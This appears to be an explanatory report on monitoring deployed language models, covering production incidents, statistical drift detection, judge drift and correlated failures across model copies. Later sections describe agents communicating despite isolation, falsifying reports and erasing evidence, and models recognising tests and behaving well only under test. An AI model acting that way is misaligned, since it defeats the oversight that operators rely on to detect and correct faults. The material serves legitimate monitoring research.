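The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a fast approximate routine picks the most probable candidates. In some configurations, this routine returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, in which calculations at two levels of numerical precision gave different answers for the most probable token. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem, but the workaround had also been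 hiding the fault in the approximate routine. After its removal, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

According to Anthropic's account, engineers tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to small "canary" groups first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can succeed despite a bad step, and also because the results were too noisy. Privacy controls then slowed the diagnosis, because engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change made that day.

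User reports were therefore essential, although the early ones looked like the usual level of complaint. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed community reports with helping it isolate the bugs. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports an objection from software developer Mike Hearn that the compiler bug called for ordinary unit tests, and that Anthropic was instead relying even more on evaluations. His objection has some merit for a routine that returns plainly wrong results, but a unit test can't detect a request that goes to the wrong server.

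### March and April 2026: three product changes

Six months later, users complained about Claude Code again. This time the model's weights and the API had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- **4 March:** Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. The change affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
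- **26 March:** An update was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier edits and repeated itself. This affected the same two models until 10 April.
- **16 April:** A new line in the system prompt told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. It affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

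Only the 26 March fault was an ordinary bug. Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting inside the product, and its tests had shown that the setting made replies much faster but slightly less intelligent. The company misjudged whether users would prefer speed or intelligence.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of which suppressed it in most of the sessions that staff ran. Finding the cause took more than a week. The missing reasoning also forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Their complaints looked unrelated to those from users who called Claude forgetful, but both groups were reporting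 the same fault.

The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a wider range of tests than before. On one test, the word limit lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% each.

A drop that small is hard to measure. If it means three percentage points on coding tasks that the model normally passes 70% of the time, a comparison of two independent runs would need about 2,900 tasks in each to detect it with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. With 300 tasks per run, the same test would reliably detect only drops of about nine points or more. Running both versions on the same tasks makes smaller drops detectable, but a modest test suite could still easily miss this one. Searching many evaluations for a drop also increases the risk of a false alarm. Anthropic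 was right not to wait for stronger evidence, because the drop appeared in both models and removing one line had almost no downside.

Users' symptoms varied widely by date and feature, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic again credits users with making the diagnosis possible, especially those who sent feedback from inside the program or posted reproducible examples. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been transparent. The company now plans to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations on every system prompt change, and release riskier changes gradually.

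### A fault in one per cent of traffic

A worked example shows why an overall average reveals so little. Suppose that 5% of replies are normally bad, by some measure such as users' ratings, and that a fault raises this to 25% in 1% of the traffic. The overall rate becomes

$$0.99 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 25\% = 5.2\%$$

The rate has risen by 20 points in the affected slice and by 0.2 points overall. A one-sided 5% test needs about 73,000 rated replies to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall rise, even if the normal rate is known exactly. In the affected slice, 16 replies are enough, and collecting them by randomly sampling all traffic takes about 1,600 replies.

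A provider doesn't know which slice to look at. If it tests 1,000 slices with the Bonferroni correction, it needs roughly 60 replies from the affected slice, or 6,000 overall. That is still less than a tenth of the replies it would need to detect the change in the overall average.

Sampling more replies may not make a small rise in the average easier to detect, because the normal rate also varies from day to day as users and tasks change. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a rise of 0.2 points takes about two weeks to detect, however many replies the provider rates each day.

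Overlapping faults make the overall record harder still to interpret. Suppose fault A affects 1% of traffic and raises its bad-reply rate by 20 points. Fault B affects another 2% and adds 10 points, and fault C affects another 0.5% and adds 40. Each lasts three weeks:

| Week | Slice A | Slice B | Slice C | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 5% | 5.2% |
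| 3 | 25% | 15% | 5% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 25% | 15% | 45% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 15% | 45% | 5.4% |
| 6 | 5% | 5% | 45% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |

Each slice has a sharp start and end that an engineer could match to a release. The overall rate rises and falls slowly, and does not return to normal when engineers repair fault A. If the standard deviation across ordinary weeks is 0.3 points, even the peak in week 4 is only two standard deviations above normal, and a week that high occurs by chance about once a year.

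Reading the complaints would not help much either. In week 4, 28 bad replies would include, on average, one example of each of the three faults and 25 ordinary failures, and the three faults probably look different from one another.

There was an unusually good comparison for the 2025 routing fault, because the same model was running almost unaffected on Google's service. With the rates assumed above, a fault in 16% of requests raises the bad-reply rate from 5% to 8.2%. Detecting that difference would take about 740 rated replies from each service, provided that the services had similar users and tasks. The deleted reasoning would have been harder to isolate, because a search for attributes that the bad replies shared could have found it only if the log recorded how long each session had been idle.

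### Sending the same prompts repeatedly

A monitor can avoid the variation in users' requests by sending a fixed set of prompts to the deployed model at regular intervals and comparing the new replies with the old ones. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a reply can differ even when the model has not changed, and the monitor has to compare distributions of replies.

Prompts on which the model is almost undecided are especially sensitive. B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), looks for prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied for first place. If the raw scores of two tokens differ by g, and no other token is a serious candidate, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

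$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

where T is the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness. Suppose the two tokens are exactly tied and a small update moves their scores apart by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50% to 50.5%, and detecting that takes about 60,000 replies. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises to 88%, and about ten replies are enough.

B3IT uses only the first token of each reply, which keeps frequent checks cheap. Its developers tested it on models they had altered, for example by removing some weights, and on live services. People monitoring a live service from outside can't see the provider's records, so they can't easily tell an unannounced change from a false alarm.

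Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that a one-token prompt with a one-token reply can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning (further training). *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses the same set of ordinary prompts for every model, so the monitor doesn't have to search for sensitive prompts again after each change. It accumulates the evidence as e-values, so the monitor can check any number of times.

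These methods detect that something has changed, and a harmless adjustment can trigger them as easily as a dangerous one. An operator who wants to know whether a model has become less safe needs prompts that test for safety.

### An instrument for disposition drift

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built such a test and measured how precise it is. *Disposition* here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting shutdown. Thirty questions test whether the model declines resources or powers its task doesn't require, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings, and a separate language model classifies the replies. A further 35 questions are harmful requests the model should refuse.

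The *null test* runs every question twice on the same model, so the two rates of acceptable answers should differ only by chance. Across 40 model configurations, the self-interest differences averaged 0.6 percentage points, and a typical one was about 3 points in either direction. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

The smallest drift that the instrument detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, that was about 3 points in a model that nearly always answered acceptably, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would improve precision far more than a better classifier would.

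Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The table gives the percentage-point change in acceptable self-interest answers compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. Only Qwen can reason before it answers.

| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
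|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | n/a |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | n/a |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen appeared unaffected until 90% of its training examples were harmful, although the same weights had already drifted far. When 75% of the examples were harmful, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. A monitor that tests only the default setting could miss such a change until an operator shortened the reasoning to save time. Reasoning also made the correctly trained model's answers more acceptable, so changing the reasoning effort could alter a safety score even if the weights stayed the same.

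Averaging also hid drift in a preliminary run on seven dispositions. The overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18.

Kaplan has not tested the instrument on a provider's updates or on large commercial models. The unmodified model's scores also differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is as large as the smallest drift the instrument can detect. A fleet operator would therefore need a separate baseline for each server or a direct comparison on the same server.

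### What fixed prompts miss

Fixed prompts can detect only the faults they trigger. A short prompt in a new session would never have triggered the deleted-reasoning bug, which occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Outside monitors of the API would also have missed all three faults of spring 2026, because those faults were in Claude Code. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API, although OpenAI presents the API version as a way to evaluate the app's model.

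Replies to prompts sent from outside also come from a mix of servers. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted to faulty servers, a monitor that sends 100 prompts has a 55% chance of reaching one at least once, and one odd reply would rarely be enough to trigger an alarm. The provider can send all 100 prompts to each group of servers separately, so that every prompt sent to the faulty group is exposed to the fault.

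Test prompts may also look like tests. When two language models rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test, the average rating was 6 out of 7. The more test-like questions showed no less drift, but the questions could still miss drift in a model that deliberately behaved well in tests.

A provider can cover more of what users do by also scoring a sample of live replies. People can't rate enough of them, so another language model, called the *judge*, usually scores them, and the judge can change too.

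### When the judge changes

*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the retailer Target uses a judge to score product recommendations, search results and offers. The judge scores each recommendation from 1 to 10, and a monitor checks the results every four hours. One fault damaged recommendations for rarely bought items in a few categories. Overall click rates could easily have hidden it, but the low scores clustered in those categories and led engineers to the faulty calculation.

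Nesen and colleagues warn that a supplier may replace the judge behind its API without notice. They did not observe such a replacement, but they measured how a new prompt affected the judge's ability to rank bad recommendations below good ones. Their score is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The new prompt lowered the score from 0.871 to 0.829 for OpenAI's o3, the judge in use, and from 0.836 to 0.528 for GPT-5.

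MOSS guards against this by comparing each run's average score with the past week's, and the past week's with the past 30 days'. It issues a warning if a run's average suddenly falls by 1.5 points, or if the 7-day and 30-day averages differ by 1.0. The second rule still misses steady declines slower than about 2.6 points a month, because the midpoints of the two windows are only 11.5 days apart. A parallel rule on the share of low scores may catch some of these.

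The thresholds are the operators' initial guesses, and Nesen and colleagues have yet to measure false alarms or detection delay. Such limited evaluation is common in this field. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool and found that only nine evaluated it in live production.

Replacing a model can do more damage than changing its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gave the same research proposals to two successive versions of a judge, Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The new version gave a single score to 93% of them, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. A monitor that switched between these versions would still have produced a score every day, but the scores would no longer have distinguished good work from bad.

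Score history alone can't show whether a model got worse or its judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) solves this with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items that people have already rated. The judge rescores the anchors at intervals. Changes in the monitored model don't affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

Suppose the average score of live replies falls by 0.5 points, and the average score of 100 anchors falls by 0.4. If the changes in individual anchor scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average change has a standard error of 0.1. A change in the judge accounts for most of the fall, and the remaining 0.1 could easily be chance. Subtracting the anchor change assumes that the judge has changed in the same way for both kinds of item. If the new judge penalises a style of answer that appears only in recent replies, the old anchors' scores will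 not change, and operators will wrongly attribute the fall to the model. They can reduce this risk by having people rate some recent replies and adding those as new anchors, while keeping the old ones so that the record stays comparable.

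## Which fleet results carry over to copies of one AI model

Methods for robot fleets assume that the units are comparable, their errors are partly independent, a reference distribution exists, the units don't influence one another, their reports are honest, and one party can see the whole fleet. Copies of a language model meet some of these assumptions better than robots do and others much worse.

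### Identical weights

Copies of a model can have exactly the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas robots of the same type are never quite alike, because lenses get scratched and motors wear. When the weights are the same, a fault in them is present in every copy, so an engineer can measure it on any of them. If a model gives dangerous advice in reply to one in 100 prompts of a certain kind, testing about 300 such prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, however many copies the provider runs. A robot operator looking for a bad batch of cameras first has to sample enough robots to include one with a bad camera.

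When some robots in a fleet have bad cameras, robots with good ones can take over. If a model's shared weights have a fault, every copy has it and none can take over, so the failure can be as widespread as the platform failure that stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan. Running more copies adds capacity but doesn't protect against this kind of fault.

Copies of one model differ in their users, instructions, tools and serving hardware. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue for comparing agents by their complete configuration, including memory and interaction history, and not just by their model. On this view, a monitor would treat a coding agent and a customer-service bot as different types of unit even if they run the same weights, much as it would a drone and a warehouse arm.

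Some customers also change the weights by fine-tuning. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made failures more alike, but sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to their own tasks) gave mixed results. Failures coincided more when developers trained only a new final layer than when they fine-tuned the model. A provider's tests on the original weights are therefore a better guide to lightly adapted copies than to heavily adapted ones.

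### A behaviour that occurs once in a million requests

Suppose a model deletes a user's files without permission once in every million requests. A customer who sends 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. A thousand such customers send ten million requests in total and can expect ten cases. There is about a 95% chance that no customer sees more than one, so each affected customer has little reason to suspect a pattern.

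Pooling the requests reveals the pattern only if the cases can be recognised. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 10,000 of the ten million requests. That number varies by about 100 by chance, so ten real cases wouldn't noticeably change the total. A second check that wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of those false flags would leave about ten false cases alongside the ten real ones, if it doesn't repeat the first classifier's mistakes.

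An average of one in a million can also hide a concentrated risk. For example, the model might delete files only in response to one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 of the total, and do so 1% of the time. If one of the 1,000 customers sends all the requests of that kind, that customer sees all ten cases. This is a sparse shift, and a customer with good records might notice it before the provider does.

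Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this kind of concentration in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict rare failures before a model's release. They measure each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can often calculate this from the model's token probabilities, which lets them measure chances far too small to observe by sampling replies.

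The highest elicitation probability rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the probability is $10^{-8}$ for the worst prompt in 100 and $10^{-6}$ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 4.5 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000. A behaviour that testers would almost certainly not have seen in 1,000 attempts then has about a one in 2,400 chance of appearing each time the worst of 100,000 prompts is run.

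When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Each forecast relies on the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so an unusual set can distort it. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real requests come from the same distribution.

### Who can add up the cases

A provider that sells access directly can count the cases among its own customers, unless it has promised not to keep their data. Many customers instead buy through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which resells models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes an arrangement in which AWS neither stores customers' prompts nor shares them with the company that made the model, so that company has no data from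 Bedrock customers to pool.

Anthropic changed the terms for its most capable models in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires every platform that offers these models to keep prompts and replies for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. According to InfoQ (2026), the cloud security researcher Chris Farris objected that AWS had broken the core value of Bedrock. At that time, AWS required customers to accept a setting that permitted data sharing with model makers before they could use certain models.

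Under AWS's current policy, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the data stays inside AWS. AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. Customers eligible for a newer scheme are exempt until the end of 2026.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes that scheme, which lets a customer keep the logs in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search the logs for patterns across sessions and accounts, then send any flags to the customer's staff. The scheme entered public beta in November 2026, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). It should work well against a stolen password or an attack within one bank. It is less suited to detecting the one-in-a-million behaviour, because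 a bank with 10,000 requests would probably get no flag, and Anthropic's announcement does not mention a tally across customers.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 customers buy directly from the provider, 250 through one cloud company and 150 through another. An update then doubles the rate of the harmful behaviour to two in a million. The table gives the chance that each party notices the increase, assuming it recognises every case, knows the old rate and keeps its false-alarm rate to at most 5%.

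| Who counts | Cases expected at the old rate | Chance of noticing the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | 0.01 | 2% |
| Smaller cloud company | 1.5 | 18% |
| Larger cloud company | 2.5 | 38% |
| Provider, direct customers only | 6 | 65% |
| Everyone together | 10 | 84% |

The three companies could reach the bottom row without sharing any conversations, because the test needs only the sum of their counts, which secure aggregation could supply. Noise that gives ε = 1 for each request would have a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with 3.2 for the count itself, so privacy is a small obstacle. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a case and use equally good classifiers, which seems harder. The published policies of Anthropic and AWS do not mention such a count.

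When people download a model's weights and run them on their own machines, nobody can count how many cases of a fault occur across all the copies. Even on Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models but not for the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Because the weights are identical, a researcher can partly make up for this by testing one copy for faults that everybody with the same version shares. But the researcher needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour, and has to guess what kinds of requests other people send. Any repair reaches only the people who choose to install it.

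### When copies fail together

Whether two copies' errors are independent depends on what people ask them. If 1,000 copies answer 1,000 unrelated questions, their identical weights don't make a pooled estimate of the error rate less accurate, because for a given error rate, one copy's error doesn't help predict another's. Errors become correlated when the requests are correlated, for example when a news event leads thousands of users to ask about the same thing on the same day.

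If several copies answer the same question, however, their errors can be almost identical. Operators create this situation when they take a majority vote or have one copy check another's work. Write p(x) for the probability that the model fails on input x. If two copies generate their answers separately, the probability that both fail on a random input X is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[p(X)^2] = E[p(X)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p(X))$$

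Suppose the model fails 5% of the time overall. If every input has the same 5% chance of failure, two copies given the same input both fail 0.25% of the time, and a majority vote among three copies fails 0.7% of the time. If the model always fails on 5% of inputs and never on the rest, two copies both fail 5% of the time, and so does a majority vote. A real model presumably falls between these extremes, and an operator can find out where by running it on the same inputs several times.

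Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a model that writes code and another that checks it. The variance becomes a covariance, which is large if the checker tends to miss the kinds of flaw the writer tends to produce. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A checker that misses 10% of independently planted flaws but 30% of the writer's has a ratio of 3. A provider that uses one copy of a model to grade another should measure this ratio before relying on the grades.

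Using a checker from another company only partly avoids shared errors, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

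In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and human ratings were also correlated across models. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Model error may not explain the whole gap, since some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every employer. A clearer result for monitoring is that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

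Experiments with programs show both the limits and the value of redundancy. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. In the new experiment, coding agents using 23 models wrote programs in three languages, and 48 programs passed an initial test. When those 48 were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

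Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program caused 56% of all the individual failures, and any two reliable programs would outvote it. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 inputs each, apparently because at least two of their members shared a mistake. Voting therefore gives very little protection against shared mistakes, though it works well against a single bad program.

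Studies disagree on whether better models always fail more alike. For generated code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that stronger models' failures resemble those of other models less, though programs in the same language tend to fail on similar inputs. But *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) finds that correlation rose with capability in simulated trading, as it had in Kim and colleagues' data.

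Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and measured how strongly the remaining behaviour was correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models. Averaging many models reduced the variance of that behaviour only from 0.021 to 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so the effective number of units can't exceed about two, however many models are averaged. The evidence that capability drives the correlation is weaker than the p-values suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and are not independent.

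In a separate simulation, copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, replacing random traders with model agents brought the price closer to the true value. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent the same commentary, falsely telling them that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and instructing them to trade on a lower estimate. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline. This is a weak test of the agents' judgement because they were following an instruction, but it shows how a shared input can lead copies to make the same error. A monitor could have detected the error by comparing prices with true values, but not by comparing each agent with its peers.

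### How much agreement is too much?

"Too much agreement" means more than some baseline, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can determine the result. In Kim and colleagues' baseline, a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any wrong option. But multiple-choice questions often contain a tempting wrong option. If three-quarters of wrong answers go to that option and the rest divide equally between two others, two unrelated models will agree 59% of the time when both are wrong, almost exactly the figure from Helm.

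Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, in which each answer option has its own difficulty. The excess agreement mostly shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independence, so no dataset can show whether models are independent without some assumption about how independent models would behave.

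Measured correlation also depends on which models are analysed together. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design. The method had treated every question they all missed as hard. The correlation appeared when the analysis included models from other companies, which got some of those questions right. Low measured agreement among copies of one model, or among its close relatives, could therefore result from analysing them without different models for comparison.

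For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 of their 38 models to estimate a baseline that accounts for tempting wrong answers. Across ten benchmarks, correlated failure stayed above this baseline on average, even among the pairs whose writing differed most. This partly answers the objection, but the baseline gives each model a single error rate per benchmark, so some of the remaining correlation could come from hard questions that every model tends to fail.

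An operator who wants redundancy needs to know how often two models both fail on the operator's own tasks, and can measure that directly without resolving the dispute. Failures on the same questions reduce the second model's protection equally, whether they occur because the questions are hard or because the models share tendencies. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Switching to a different model might fix a shared tendency, while a hard question may need a calculator, a formal check or a person.

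### Finding something to compare with

Unlike a robot's training images, a language model's training text is a poor reference for the requests it receives in use, because people don't write web pages the way they ask for help. A sample of last month's requests is better, but it reflects last month's customers and product features. Jones and colleagues similarly note that beta-test data make test prompts more like real use but don't account for changes over time.

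A provider can keep the old version of a model and run it on today's requests, which gives it a reference that a robot fleet lacks, since an operator can't run last month's fleet on today's streets. Suppose an update raises the share of bad replies from 5% to 5.5%. Comparing last month's replies with this month's takes about 24,600 rated replies from each month to detect the rise with 80% power, and a change in users could produce the same difference. If both versions instead answer the same requests, and the new version alone fails on 1% of them while the old version alone fails on 0.5%, about 3,700 requests are enough, and a change in users can't explain the result.

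Running the same stored requests through two model versions works best for single replies. An agent that sends emails or edits a live database can't repeat a task without repeating its effects, and once the two versions take different first steps, they face different situations. The provider also needs permission to store requests and process them again, and customers who pay for zero data retention have refused it.

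### Units that influence one another

Most pooling formulas assume that each unit's evidence is independent. This assumption is already less accurate when robots block each other in traffic. AI agents can also exchange information directly. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate.

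Contact between agents changes what a count means. Suppose each agent that misbehaves leads an average of R others to do the same, and each of those leads R more. If R is below one, a single spontaneous case grows into a chain with an average length of

$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

With R = 0.8, the average chain contains five cases, so ten cases may come from only two independent events. In a simple model where the number of agents each agent influences follows a Poisson distribution, the variance of the total count is 25 times that of independent cases with the same average, and the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 16. An operator who used the threshold from the one-in-a-million example would raise far too many false alarms about a change in the model. If R is above one, a single case can spread through much of the fleet, and waiting for a statistically significant count would be a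 serious mistake.

The operator therefore has to log which agents have been in contact with each other, including through shared files and tools, and count how many separate origins the cases have as well as the cases themselves. In a staged rollout, updated agents can also pass instructions or bad behavior to agents on the old version. When that happens, the two groups become more alike, and comparing them underestimates the update's effect.

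### Honest reports

A robot's sensor may break, but it can't deceive anyone, whereas an agent that reports on its own work may misstate what it did. METR (2026) rates agent incidents partly by how much the agent deceived people, for example by lying to users or erasing evidence. In the incident with the communicating agents, about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, though all the falsification it saw was small-scale.

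Dishonest reports are harder to handle statistically when all units share the same weights. Methods for combining untrustworthy reports, such as the secure-aggregation protocol Armadillo, usually assume that most units are honest. That may be reasonable when attackers have to take over robots one at a time. But if a model tends to misreport in a certain situation, nearly every copy in that situation may do so, leaving the monitor without the honest majority these methods require.

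Operators can avoid much of this problem by recording actions in logs the agent doesn't control. A provider's servers can log each tool call, and the system that receives a command can log what it did. An operator could also check the agents' own reports on a random sample of tasks. If none of 300 checked reports is false, the true rate of false reports is probably below 1%. But that figure applies to ordinary tasks, and is weak evidence of how agents report when they have something to hide.

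### When the model recognises a test

Unlike a robot's camera, a language model might recognise when it is being tested, for example by Kaplan's questions about disposition, and change its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of real requests of a certain kind, but recognises 90% of test prompts and behaves well on those. The measured rate would then be 0.1%. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error is only 0.01 percentage points, so the wrong figure looks precise. Testing more copies doesn't help, because they all recognise the same prompts.

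Test recognition also undermines Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which depend on test prompts being a fair sample of real requests. It weakens the main advantage of identical weights too. An engineer can still measure a fault in the weights on any copy, but only under conditions where the fault appears.

Evidence from real use therefore becomes more valuable. A provider could build tests from recent real requests, with the original instructions and tools, and compare the results with what the model did for users. If a behavior occurred in 0.1% of test cases and 1% of real ones, about 830 rated cases from each group would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. If the rates were one in ten million and one in a million, it would take roughly eight million cases from each group, and only the pooled traffic of many customers could supply that many real requests.
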